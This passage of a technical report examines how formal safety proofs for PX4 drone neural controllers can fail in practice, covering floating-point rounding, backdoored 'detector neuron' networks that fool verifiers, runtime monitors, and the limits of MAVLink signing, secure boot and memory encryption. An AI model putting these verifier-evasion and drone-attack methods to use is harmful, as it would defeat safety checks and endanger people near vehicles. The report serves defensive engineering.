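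This proof rules out errors like the two in PX4's radio parsers, the wrong size check and the missing one. Somebody still has to write the description correctly, and the proof assistant and the C compiler are now part of the trusted base. The generated parser can also accept a well-formed message that contains a false reading, so the safety proof's limit on sensor error has to cover that case. The guarantee applies only to the parser's own memory accesses. Even if PX4 had used EverParse for every MAVLink message, the log code could still have overflowed its buffer, because the overlong path came from a file that the drone read after the request had passed all its checks.

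## Carrying the proof from the network to the program that runs

Even if no stray write changes the controller's memory, the running program computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The proof treats weights and readings as real numbers, whereas a chip rounds after almost every operation. To extend the proof to the program, an engineer has to show either that the difference is too small to matter or that safety doesn't depend on the network's exact output.

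### How precision and order change a result

Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits. They can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but only every second one just above it, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. A program that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in 32 bits therefore gets 0. It gets the correct answer, 1, if it uses 64 bits or subtracts before adding the 1.

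The order matters because every neuron adds up a list of products. In the first layer of PX4's network, each neuron adds 15 products and a bias. In exact arithmetic any order gives the same sum, but a real machine rounds as it adds, so the order can change the result. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists several things that can change the order: parallel hardware, libraries that switch between algorithms for the same layer depending on the workload, and runtimes that merge layers to save time. Different compilers also supply mathematical functions that round differently. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, does not record the order of operations, so a proof about an ONNX file leaves open which program it describes. Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the implementation gap.

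Quantisation replaces floating-point weights with small integers, usually 8-bit, to save memory and time. Integer sums come out the same in any order unless they overflow, so quantisation avoids the discrepancies that reordering can cause in floating-point sums. But the rounded weights define a different network, so a proof about the original weights does not automatically apply to it.

Rounding can also make a true property false. SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's output, is x / (|x| + 1), and in exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two 32-bit inputs for which it does decrease, from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. Adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up, so it grows proportionally more than the numerator.

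Rounding is harmless for the crosswind car. The simplest controller, −2·x0 + x1, has a rounding error below one millionth for readings up to 3.25, and ψ allows an error of almost 1.25. A trained network uses up part of that allowance. An engineer can have the solver prove a stricter limit, such as 1.24, and keep the remaining 0.01 for rounding.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds what the network would output in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers. A practically sound verifier correctly bounds what the deployed program outputs, for every order of operations that its hardware and libraries might use. They prove that theoretical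 soundness does not imply practical soundness.

Their argument concerns interval arithmetic, which many verifiers use. The verifier replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in 32 bits, the first addition gives the interval from 2^24 to 2^24 + 2, and the subtraction gives 0 to 2. This interval contains both the exact answer, 1, and the program's answer, 0. But if the verifier subtracts first, no step needs rounding and the interval contains only 1. That result is theoretically sound, but it excludes the 0 that a program working from left to right outputs.

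The proposition generalises this to any environment that allows every order of addition. For some input and some order, the program can produce an output outside the interval. If the program always adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, the interval contains the program's output. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't solve the problem in general, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the order with the lowest result can't be found efficiently.

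To show that the gap is exploitable, they built networks that behave differently in one environment. To a classifier of handwritten digits that is 98.11 percent accurate, they added a neuron that detects how the machine computes sums. When the detector triggers, the network's accuracy falls to 0.11 percent. In the table, ω is 2^24 for 32-bit numbers and 2^53 for 64-bit ones. The eight environments combine two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images.

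| Network | Sum in the detector neuron | Where it misbehaved | Verifiers that found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | At the chosen precision | None |
| Order1 | Four quarters of ω, then 1, then four quarters of −ω, 15 times over | 5 of 8 environments | All |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 2/512, then ω − ω | 1 of 8 environments | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω − ω | None of the 8 | None |

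MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three tested configurations of β-CROWN missed Order2. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order2 to luck, such as wider intervals, because their theory rules out any guarantee. The environment can also change unintentionally. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, Order1 failed on single images and worked normally on batches of ten.

Order3 never misbehaved, so the verifiers were arguably right about it in practice. Szász and colleagues reply that a verifier should cover all the orders that a complex machine might use, because nobody can reliably list them. Their argument is more convincing for a GPU than for a flight controller, where a single processor core normally runs the same instructions in the same order every time. An engineer can find out that order and have the verifier follow it.

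Researchers already knew that rounding could make a verifier's claims false. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) refuted MIPVerify's claims about unmodified networks. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then took the nearby image closest to being misclassified and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 at a time to its pixels until the network misclassified it when run. The attack worked against several of PyTorch's implementations of the same layers, though each implementation needed its own images.

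According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision, whereas a change in the order of operations is enough to trigger their own networks. Jia and Rinard's main attack also finds individual inputs at the edge of what the verifier can prove, while a detector neuron can make nearly every answer wrong. However, the attacker must control the weights to insert a detector.

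How much rounding matters depends on where the network came from. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors itself. It certifies that the network gives every image within a given distance of a test image the same classification as the test image. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. A search at the distances that matter in practice found none.

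Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and made the output layer cancel the addition. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers introduce rounding errors that overwhelm the small values. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to a network for small colour photographs made at least 370 certificates (7.9 percent) false.

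Rounding is probably a minor risk for a team that trains its own network and keeps some margin, but a team verifying someone else's network can't assume this, because the supplier could have designed it to exploit rounding. Such an attack doesn't require a memory error.

### Proving that the rounding error fits the margin

Murray's remedy is to calculate the largest possible rounding error and subtract it from the margin, which is the lead of the winning class's score over each other class. An image gets a certificate only if

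margin − L·ε − (rounding error at the image + largest rounding error within distance ε) > 0.

Here L limits how fast the margin can change in exact arithmetic, and ε is the distance. The rounding error appears twice because the argument goes from the program's output to exact arithmetic at one image and back at another. For a sum of n products in 32-bit floating point, the error is at most about n/2^24 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition.

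For the Order3 detector, this formula gives an error bound of about 515. The exact output is 512 and the worst program output is 0, so the bound covers the worst case, and a certifier that used it would not certify the result. Murray checked the theory in the Rocq theorem prover for additions in one fixed order, but the certifier that people run is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct. The method excludes functions such as tanh, whose floating-point versions add their own rounding errors. It also covers only a single classification, so a safety proof for a controller must also connect the error to the physics of the system.

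Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, make that connection for fixed-point arithmetic. A fixed-point number is an integer with an implied scale, such as a count of thousandths. Its rounding error has a known limit, which is why Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible route to practical soundness. The method extends the 2024 work on cruise control by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, and has three steps:

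1. Check that the rules for safe control leave room for error. In every state, at least one permitted action must stay safe even if an opponent changes it by up to δ.
2. Prove that the network's own action stays safe under every such change. This covers operation without a time limit.
3. Generate a fixed-point program whose error is at most δ.

The first step can fail even for a system with a valid safety proof. Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall can only drive forwards, and may choose any speed v that keeps p − T·v at or above 0, where T is the time between commands. At the wall the only permitted speed is 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier only delays the collision, because small errors can still push the robot forwards. If the robot can also reverse, it can choose a speed that leaves room for the error.

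Teuber and colleagues found the same flaw in the earlier rules for cruise control, which assumed that the car could brake at exactly its maximum strength. They revised the rules and proved the new ones safe. Verifying the network, which has over 12,000 parameters, took 9.3 minutes when accounting for errors and 2.02 minutes otherwise. They also verified two networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which needed 42-bit numbers to stay within the permitted error.

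The margin can also make the program faster. For a simple robot controller with δ = 0.25, a 32-bit program had an error of about 0.000005 and took 68 machine cycles. A program that used the margin needed at most 17 bits and 30 cycles. In both cases the trusted base includes Daisy, which limits the error and writes the program in C++, and the compiler that turns the C++ into a circuit.

A more direct approach would be to verify the network's C code itself. Manino and colleagues tried eight automatic software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool returned a correct result for 11 percent of the programs and a wrong result for 3 percent. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

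### VeriPhy: from a proved model to machine code

A small runtime monitor that checks the network's commands is easier to prove correct. The VeriPhy tool chain (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) produces such a monitor as machine code, with proofs that connect it to a model of the physics.

In their example, a robot drives towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The model allows any speed from 0 to V if d ≥ ε·V, and otherwise only a stop. A person uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with physics, to prove that d never falls below 0. The model doesn't specify which permitted speed to use, so any controller can choose, including a learned one.

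From this proof, VeriPhy derives two tests. The control monitor accepts a new speed v′ only if

(d ≥ ε·V and 0 ≤ v′ ≤ V) or v′ = 0.

If a command fails the test, the program sends a speed of 0 instead. The robot's top speed was 25 cm per second and ε was 0.22 seconds, so ε·V is 5.5 cm. At any smaller distance, the monitor accepts only a stop.

The other test, the plant monitor, compares each new reading with the model. It checks that no more than ε seconds have passed and that the remaining distance is enough for the rest of the interval at the current speed. If this test fails, the real world no longer matches the model, and the program hands over to ordinary recovery code that has no guarantee. The whole loop, which Bohrer and colleagues call a sandbox, restricts commands but does not isolate memory.

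To run the tests on a chip, VeriPhy represents each number by a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers. A comparison is then true, false or unknown, and the program treats unknown as a failure. Rounding can therefore cause an unnecessary stop but cannot let an unsafe command through. The robot measures distance in micrometres, and its longest distance, 75 cm, fits in 20 bits.

The final program is in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a proof that the machine code behaves like the source code. Each stage has its own theorem:

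| Stage | What the theorem guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the robot | The distance never falls below 0 | The real robot behaves like the model |
| Loop with monitors | The distance never falls below 0, whatever the external controller chooses | The monitors and the fallback are correct, which other proofs establish |
| 32-bit arithmetic | A test that comes out true is true of the real numbers | The bounds contain the true sensor values |
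| CakeML program | It behaves like the loop, or stops because the initial check or the plant monitor fails | External functions meet their specifications, and someone eventually ends the loop |
| Machine code | It behaves like the CakeML program, or exits because memory runs out | The CakeML compiler's own assumptions hold |

A final theorem combines these to show that the real robot is in a safe state if the initial check passes, the loop ends normally, memory does not run out and the external functions work as specified.

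On the developer's computer, the parts that must still be trusted are the cores of two other theorem provers (about 12,000 lines in all), the hand translation of definitions between them, a parser for proof files and the solver for real arithmetic. A verified checker rechecks the KeYmaera X proof for the robot in 6.5 seconds, so a mistake in KeYmaera X alone would not let a false proof through. On the robot, the sensor and motor drivers must be trusted, and the external controller must not access the monitor's memory.

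Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi. They gave it a faulty controller that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm.

### What a monitor replaces and what it needs

In the crosswind proof, the solver shows in advance that the network meets ψ for every possible reading. A monitor instead checks ψ for one command at a time. The other half of the proof covers every function that meets ψ, so it applies to any combination of network and fallback that the monitor allows. Safety no longer depends on the network's size, rounding errors or order of addition. A team can also retrain the network without a new proof, although a badly trained one may trigger the fallback so often that the vehicle is useless.

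Suppose the crosswind car has such a monitor, with −2·x0 + x1 as the fallback, and a stray write changes the weight −2 to 0 as before. At the first step, the readings are 1 and 0, and the damaged network returns 0. The monitor computes |0 + 2·1 − 0| = 2, which exceeds 1.25, and sends the fallback's command, −2, instead. At the next two steps, the damaged network's commands happen to pass. The car's positions are 1, 0 and 0, the same as with an intact network.

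The monitor does not help if the readings freeze at 0. The controller returns 0, the test gives 0, and the car still leaves the road. VeriPhy's additional check on the readings does not catch every such case either. If the robot's distance reading freezes at 50 cm, that reading passes both monitors every time while the robot drives into the obstacle. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes correct sensor values.

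A monitor therefore needs correct readings, intact memory for its own code and data, enough processor time to run on schedule, and control over every path to the motors, including any that go through the operating system. The original network has similar requirements, but the monitor has less code and data that must be protected, with a few comparisons and constants instead of 3,236 weights and an interpreter.

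### How far TorchLean and proof-carrying code reach

Other projects try to reduce the differences between the network that runs and the one that is verified. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for building neural networks in Lean, a theorem prover that is also a programming language. Normally a developer exports a trained network to another format before verifying it, and the two versions can differ. The framework defines the network once, as a graph of operations with an exact mathematical meaning, and uses that graph to run the network, compute bounds and check results from outside solvers.

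The graph can use real numbers, intervals or 32-bit floating-point numbers. For floating point, TorchLean includes a bit-level model of the arithmetic, and George and colleagues prove that it agrees with the expected rounding for basic operations that do not overflow. This closes much of the gap between real numbers and floating point, but the exact model is very slow. In one experiment with a neural controller, a refinement step took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with the exact model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

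TorchLean's proofs cover the graph but not the code that computes it at practical speeds, which is either Lean's built-in floating-point operations or C and CUDA code for graphics processors. George and colleagues state that this code's results must match the graph's, under conditions that include the layout of data in memory and whether two buffers overlap. Where they have only tested this agreement, they record it as an assumption. An overflow in one of the C functions would violate that assumption.

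*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) applies an older idea, proof-carrying code, to programs that contain a neural network. In proof-carrying code, programmers write a program and its proof together so that the two stay consistent. The paper's proof has the same two parts as the one for the crosswind car, plus a statement that connects them: if the network meets its specification, then the network together with the code that prepares its inputs and converts its outputs has the property that the rest of the safety proof needs. On PX4, this statement would cover the code that converts the drone's state to the coordinates used in training and rescales the four outputs. Including this code in the proof is useful because a wrong sign or unit there can crash the drone even if the network meets its specification.

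The approach has also reduced the need to trust solvers. Marabou can produce evidence for its results, but the first checker for this evidence was written in C++ and had not been proved correct. Other researchers then rewrote the checker in Imandra and proved it correct. Komendantskaya lists building such checkers into languages like Vehicle as future work. But a checked result would still apply to a network in exact arithmetic, and Cordeiro and colleagues do not count Vehicle among the tools that address the implementation gap.

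TorchLean stops at a precise description of the network's 32-bit arithmetic, and the Vehicle approach stops at a description of the software around the network. Of the three, only VeriPhy has a proof that reaches machine code, and that proof covers only the monitor. In all three, an ordinary inference runtime still executes the network at full speed.

### A verified compiler and the C code linked to its output

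A verified compiler guarantees that the machine code does what the source code specifies, apart from permitted exceptions such as running out of memory, though testers have found bugs in the unproved parts of such compilers. CompCert, a verified C compiler, offers this guarantee only for programs whose behaviour the C language defines, which excludes programs that overflow a buffer. Compiling a faulty radio parser with CompCert would therefore not make it safe.

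CakeML avoids this problem for its own code because the language rules out memory errors. But a CakeML program can't read a sensor or drive a motor by itself, so VeriPhy's monitor calls six external functions. The user writes them in C, starting from templates that VeriPhy generates. About 150 lines of specification describe what each function may do. The sensing function, for example, receives an array with one place for each sensor, fills it with the current values and changes nothing else.

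The compiler's theorem assumes that the C code follows this specification. If the sensing function overflows its array, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the program, including the parts written in CakeML. The theorem also does not require the compiled code to check for changes that the specification excludes.

The learned controller enters through one of the same six functions. VeriPhy's proof holds whatever command the controller returns, provided that its code never writes to the monitor's memory. If a team links a C++ inference runtime into the same program, meeting that condition depends on every memory access in the runtime. Suppose the robot is 3 cm from the obstacle and a stray write changes the monitor's stored distance to 50 cm. The monitor then accepts full speed, 25 cm per second, and the robot hits the obstacle after 0.12 seconds, before the next check.

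## Deciding what cryptography can contribute

A safety proof can fail if a stranger sends commands to the vehicle, or if an inference runtime overwrites the distance stored by a monitor that shares its memory. Cryptography can prevent the first failure but not the second, so a team that relies on a safety proof needs to know which parts of its own system cryptography protects.

### What encryption, authentication codes and signatures establish

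Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, but it does not by itself prevent changes to the message. Many ciphers generate a stream of bits from the key and flip the message's bits wherever the stream has a 1. Suppose a command is the number 2, which is 00000010 in binary, and the stream is 01101100. The encrypted byte is then 01101110. If an attacker flips the second-to-last bit, the byte decrypts to 00000000, which changes the command from 2 to 0 without the attacker knowing the key. For this reason, OWASP's *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* recommends message signing and timestamp checks for drone messages even on encrypted links.

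A message authentication code detects such changes. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver, who has the same key, recomputes it. If the codes match, the message came from someone who holds the key, and nobody has changed it since. A digital signature does the same with two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Only the sender can produce the signature, so it identifies one signer, whereas a message authentication code could have come from anyone who holds the shared key.

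None of this prevents a message from corrupting the memory of the program that receives it. A message that gives its length as 70 bytes overflows an unchecked 64-byte buffer whether or not its signature is valid.

### How MAVLink signs a message

Version 2 of the MAVLink protocol can add 13 bytes to the end of each message. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, one byte identifies the link, six hold a timestamp, and six hold the signature:

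signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key, header, payload, checksum, link ID, timestamp)

MAVLink's "signature" is really an authentication code, because both ends hold the same 32-byte key. The code is 48 bits of a 256-bit SHA-256 hash, so a random guess succeeds about once in 281 trillion tries. An attacker sending 1,000 forged messages a second would need about 8,900 years on average to get one accepted.

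The timestamp prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded message. It counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message from the same sender on the same link. The receiver also rejects messages whose timestamp is more than a minute behind its own.

That defence is weaker just after a restart. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that PX4 saves its timestamp during an orderly shutdown, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved value then usually dates from when someone installed the key. Until the drone gets the current time, it could accept messages recorded during an earlier flight.

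### One signed command from the radio to the motors

Suppose a ground station sends a drone a new target position. In PX4's Offboard mode, where an outside computer supplies the targets, the code that receives MAVLink messages publishes them on an internal topic, TrajectorySetpoint, as a user notes in the forum post *Offboard problem MAVLink + PX4 Autopilot v1.15.0*. PX4's neural module reads its target from the same topic. If a team connects the two, a signed command takes this route:

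| Stage | What happens | Cryptographic protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station | An operator or a program chooses the target | None |
| Signing | The MAVLink library computes the signature | Begins here |
| Radio | Others can read the message but cannot change it unnoticed | Yes |
| Parser on the drone | The parser copies the message into a buffer | The signature is there, but the parser has not checked it |
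| Signature check | The library compares the signature and the timestamp | Ends here |
| Message receiver | PX4 publishes the target on TrajectorySetpoint | None |
| Neural module | The network computes four outputs, and the module publishes them on ActuatorMotors | None |
| Motor driver | The driver sends the outputs to the motors | None |

After the signature check, the target is an ordinary number in the memory that PX4's modules share. If a stray write changes it from 5 metres to 500, the network receives 500, and no later stage compares that value with the signed message. A safety proof would cover the network's calculation, and the signature covers the radio link, but neither protects the memory between them.

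A signature can't make a message arrive, either, and an attacker can jam the radio without a key. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, if the targets stop arriving for longer than a set time, the drone leaves Offboard mode and tries to land or takes another emergency action. A safety argument for a drone under remote control needs to include that action.

### Code that runs before the signature check

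The receiver has to read part of a message before it can check the signature, if only to find out where the message ends. An older copy of MAVLink's C parser, available in the documentation of the robotics framework ROS, shows how much code this involves. The parser reads one byte at a time. Before it reads and checks the 13 signature bytes, it records the length, the sender and the message number, copies the payload into a buffer, looks up the message number in a table, fills any missing payload bytes with zeros and compares a checksum. The checksum detects errors caused by radio noise but doesn't stop attackers, because anyone can compute it without a key.

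Copying the payload is safe in the default build. The length field is a single byte, so it can't exceed 255, and the buffer has room for 255 bytes.

The table lookup in this copy contains a memory error. It searches the table by repeatedly halving the range, but starts with an upper limit one position too high. In a table with four entries, at positions 0 to 3, a search for a message number higher than any in the table examines position 2, then 3, then 4, which is past the end. The parser reads only a few bytes there and normally concludes that the message is unknown, so the error is probably harmless. But any sender can trigger it without the key. Teams that use MAVLink should check which version of this function their build contains.

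PX4 also accepts heartbeats and radio status reports without a valid signature on any link, and aircraft traffic and collision warnings without one on links set up for a traffic receiver. Someone without the signing key can therefore reach the code that handles these four messages. They can also reach the parser for CRSF, the pilot's radio protocol, because MAVLink signing does not cover it.

### Authentic messages from a compromised sender

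PX4 uses one key for everything that communicates with the drone over MAVLink, including the ground station, the companion computer, the camera and the gimbal that holds it. Any device with the key can sign messages as any other. An attacker who takes over the gimbal can therefore send messages that PX4 will accept as the ground station's.

Separate keys would limit this. The MAVLink specification allows an implementation to use a different key for each connection, although the standard C and Python libraries support only one per link. But if the attacker takes over the ground station, the station's messages carry valid signatures however the keys are arranged. The attacker can then send malformed messages that exploit an error in the drone's software, or well-formed but harmful commands.

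### Memory errors in the cryptographic library

The code that checks signatures and decrypts messages has to parse input from strangers. The best-known error in such parsing is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library written in C. OpenSSL implements TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, which has an optional heartbeat message that the recipient sends back to show that the connection still works. The message includes a length field, which OpenSSL did not check against the amount of data received. If a message contained one byte but gave a length of 65,535, OpenSSL sent back that byte and whatever followed it in memory. The missing bounds check could reveal up to 64 kB of memory (OpenSSL, 2014).

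OpenSSL's developers fixed several more memory errors in 2026. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)*, describes one in the code for CMS, a format for signed and encrypted messages. Some ciphers need a starting value with each message. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length and before any authentication, so an attacker needed no key to crash the program or possibly run code in it.

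Checking a signature can cause a memory error. OpenSSL (2026) reports that a crafted signed message could make the verification function free memory that still belonged to the calling program. The program could then crash, or possibly run the attacker's code, when it next used that memory.

Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, describes an error that resembles the crosswind car's damaged weight. An attacker takes a legitimate encrypted message and changes one byte to select a different method of unwrapping the key. Decryption fails, as it should, but OpenSSL has already written eight zero bytes past the end of a buffer. This usually causes a crash. If a network's weights followed that buffer in memory, two 32-bit weights would become 0.

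All three errors were outside OpenSSL's FIPS module, the part that holds the algorithms for US government certification. They were in how the code around the ciphers handled message formats and memory. Formally verified libraries reduce the risk, though testers have found bugs in their unverified parts too.

MAVLink signing adds much less code than OpenSSL would. The MAVLink library includes its own SHA-256 routine, and its signature block always has the same 13-byte layout. However, *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that PX4's implementation has not been audited, although the signing protocol was audited during drafting. The guide's alternative is to secure the whole link with an encrypted radio or a virtual private network. This uses standard, reviewed cryptography and also hides the messages from eavesdroppers, but it can add a larger library to the trusted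 base.

### Keys and the signature check in shared memory

A program needs its key in memory while it checks messages, so any error that lets an attacker read memory may reveal the key. CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)* notes that attackers could keep requesting 64 kB of memory at a time until they found the secrets they wanted. PX4 loads its key from a file on the SD card, and in a flat build every module can read the memory that holds it. Anyone who can remove the card can copy the key.

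Wiping a key from memory after use helps, but it is easy to get wrong. QGroundControl, a ground station program, keeps its signing key in a plain fixed-size array rather than its software framework's usual byte array, which can make a separate copy when the program tries to change it. Wiping a key stored in the usual byte array could clear the new copy and leave the old one in memory.

A stray write can also switch off the signature check. MAVLink's C parser finds the key through a pointer. If that pointer is zero, the checking function immediately returns "valid", because a zero pointer normally means that nobody has set up signing. On a 32-bit flight controller, overwriting the pointer with four zero bytes would make the drone accept every message. PX4 refuses to change its signing settings while the motors are armed, but that rule applies only to requests that arrive as messages, not to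 stray writes.

### CVE-2026-1579, where authentication was missing

Sometimes the vulnerability is simply missing cryptography. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (March 2026) warned that MAVLink does not require authentication by default. Unless signing is on, anyone with access to the MAVLink connection can send PX4 any message, including one that opens a command shell. The advisory names PX4 version 1.16.0 and rates the flaw, CVE-2026-1579, 9.8 out of 10 for severity, compared with 7.1 for the overflow in PX4's radio parser. CISA knew of no attacks that exploited the missing authentication when it published the advisory.

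On an unsecured PX4 link, an attacker can delete files, disarm the motors or end the flight without exploiting a memory error. According to PX4's hardening guide, the developers deliberately leave links open by default for development and testing, and the integrator is responsible for securing a deployed drone.

The same access can break a safety proof without a crash. One ordinary message can change any flight parameter, including the thrust coefficient PX4 uses to scale the neural network's outputs. The stranger could therefore change the thrust in every motor command without altering the weights, the readings or the program.

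Turning on signing stops anyone without the key from doing this, as long as the owner installs a key before an attacker does. PX4 accepts the first key in an unsigned message over any link, because it has no earlier key to check the message against. An attacker who installs a key first can lock out the real ground station until someone removes the key file from the SD card. The PX4 project therefore advises owners to install the key over a trusted connection such as USB before using the drone on an open link.

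### Secure boot and remote attestation

Signatures can cover programs as well as messages. In secure boot, a chip first runs a small program that its manufacturer has fixed in read-only memory. This program hashes the firmware, checks the vendor's signature on the hash, and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid. On larger computers, each program then checks the next one before starting it.

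Remote attestation lets another computer find out which program a device has started:

1. The other computer sends the device a random number.
2. Protected hardware or code on the device signs this number together with the hash of the firmware, using a private key that the firmware cannot read.
3. The other computer checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. The random number shows that the answer is new.

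Vehicle's hash links a safety proof to a network file, and these tools can extend that link to the firmware on a drone. If the firmware includes the weights, its hash covers them too, so attestation can show that the drone started with the approved network. The team still has to record which firmware contains which verified network, because converting the network for TFLM changes its hash.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is free of errors. If the vendor signed PX4 firmware with the overflow in its radio parser, secure boot will start it. The signature also stays valid after the vendor releases a repaired version. To prevent an attacker from reinstalling the old one, the chip has to store the lowest version number it may run.

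Secure boot also checks the program only at the start. Like a checksum over the weights, attestation does not detect a stray write that later changes a pointer to them. Hashing the RAM during flight would not work directly, because the network's inputs and intermediate results change 650 times a second. A program could hash only the values that should stay constant, such as the pointers, but in a flat build a stray write could damage that program as easily as the pointers it checks.

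### Pointer authentication

So far, cryptography has protected data in transit but not a computation in progress. Pointer authentication is a partial exception because it works inside a running program. The processor computes a short code from an address, a secret key and a context value, such as the current position of the stack. It stores the code with the address and checks it before using the address again. The key is kept in processor registers that ordinary program code can't read.

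Suppose a buffer overflow overwrites a function's return address. An attacker can't compute the matching code without the key, so the check fails and the program normally crashes. On 64-bit Arm processors with 48-bit addresses, the code is stored in unused bits of the pointer and is at most 15 bits long. With 15 bits, a random guess is right once in 32,768 tries on average, and each wrong guess normally causes a crash. In 2022, however, researchers at MIT showed that an attack called PACMAN could identify correct guesses on Apple's M1 chip without causing crashes. The attack uses speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them.

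Pointer authentication usually adds a few instructions at the start and end of each function, and it needs support from the chip. Newer Arm microcontrollers such as the Cortex-M85 offer 32-bit authentication codes, but the Cortex-M7 in the test drone lacks the feature.

Pointer authentication would not help the crosswind car, because its damaged weight is a number, not an address. The pointers to PX4's weights are better candidates, since 64-bit Arm processors can also authenticate pointers to data. Compilers commonly protect only return addresses, so a developer would have to add protection for these pointers. If two weight pointers had the same context value, an attacker could still swap them, and both would pass the check. If the check fails, the controller crashes instead of being hijacked, and the drone's safety depends on what happens when commands stop.

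### Memory encryption with integrity checks

Some server processors encrypt data before it leaves the chip for main memory and decrypt it on the way back. Those with integrity checks also store an authentication code for each block of memory. If someone changes a block from outside the chip, the code no longer matches and the processor rejects the data. An attacker could still put back an old block together with its old code. To detect that, the processor needs a tree of counters that records the latest version of every block.

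The checks take up memory and slow down access to it. Intel's first processors with this feature, SGX, reserved 128 MB and used about a quarter of it for the checking data. Later server versions dropped the tree to protect far more memory. They also encrypted the same data at the same address the same way every time, so someone watching the memory connection could recognise repeated values. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University exploited this in an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a probe between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and recovered secret keys, including keys for remote attestation. Someone with an attestation key can forge reports about which program a machine is running.

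A more basic gap is that memory encryption doesn't stop memory errors inside the program. When the radio parser writes past its buffer, the write passes through the same encryption hardware as any other. The processor encrypts the wrong value, stores a correct authentication code for it and later accepts it as genuine. This is consistent with the rule, because the encryption protects data on a channel, here the connection to memory, and the processor is both sender and receiver. Memory encryption would also do little for the test drone, whose RAM is on the same chip as the processor.

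### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference is a true counterexample, because it concerns the computation itself. It shows that a given output came from running a particular network on a particular input. The method has three steps:

1. The network's owner publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them much as a hash does.
2. The computer that runs the network expresses each operation as equations and produces a short proof that its output satisfies them all.
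3. The receiver checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output, without running the network again.

For the simplest crosswind controller, the equation is output = −2·x0 + x1. With readings of 1 and 0, the only correct output is −2. The car with the damaged weight returns 0, which doesn't satisfy the equation, so it has practically no chance of producing a valid proof. A receiver that requires a proof would reject the command without trusting the inference runtime or the memory it uses. If a solver has also proved that the committed network meets ψ, every output with a valid proof meets ψ.

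Cryptographic proofs generally use whole-number arithmetic, so the solver has to verify the quantised network. Addition and multiplication are easy to write as equations, but comparisons and curved functions such as tanh need extra equations or lookup tables.

Proving speed is the main obstacle for a controller. On the test drone's microcontroller, a prover would have to finish in the roughly 1,400 microseconds left in each control cycle, about 15 times as long as the network takes to run. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor, which is probably hundreds of times as long as the run itself.

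Small controllers can also be checked without cryptography. A second processor could run PX4's network again and compare the results, which would probably take less time than checking a cryptographic proof on the same chip. A monitor for ψ needs even less computation. Proofs of inference are more useful when the receiver can't repeat the calculation, because the network is too large or its owner keeps the weights secret.

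A valid proof does not show that the input was accurate, so, like the monitor, it would not protect the crosswind car from frozen readings. Sensors could sign their readings, but a signature would not reveal a sensor fault or a stray write that happened before signing. The receiver also needs a safe command to send when it rejects an output. If the receiver shares an address space with the inference runtime, a stray write can change the output after the receiver checks the proof.

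## Isolating the controller from unproved software

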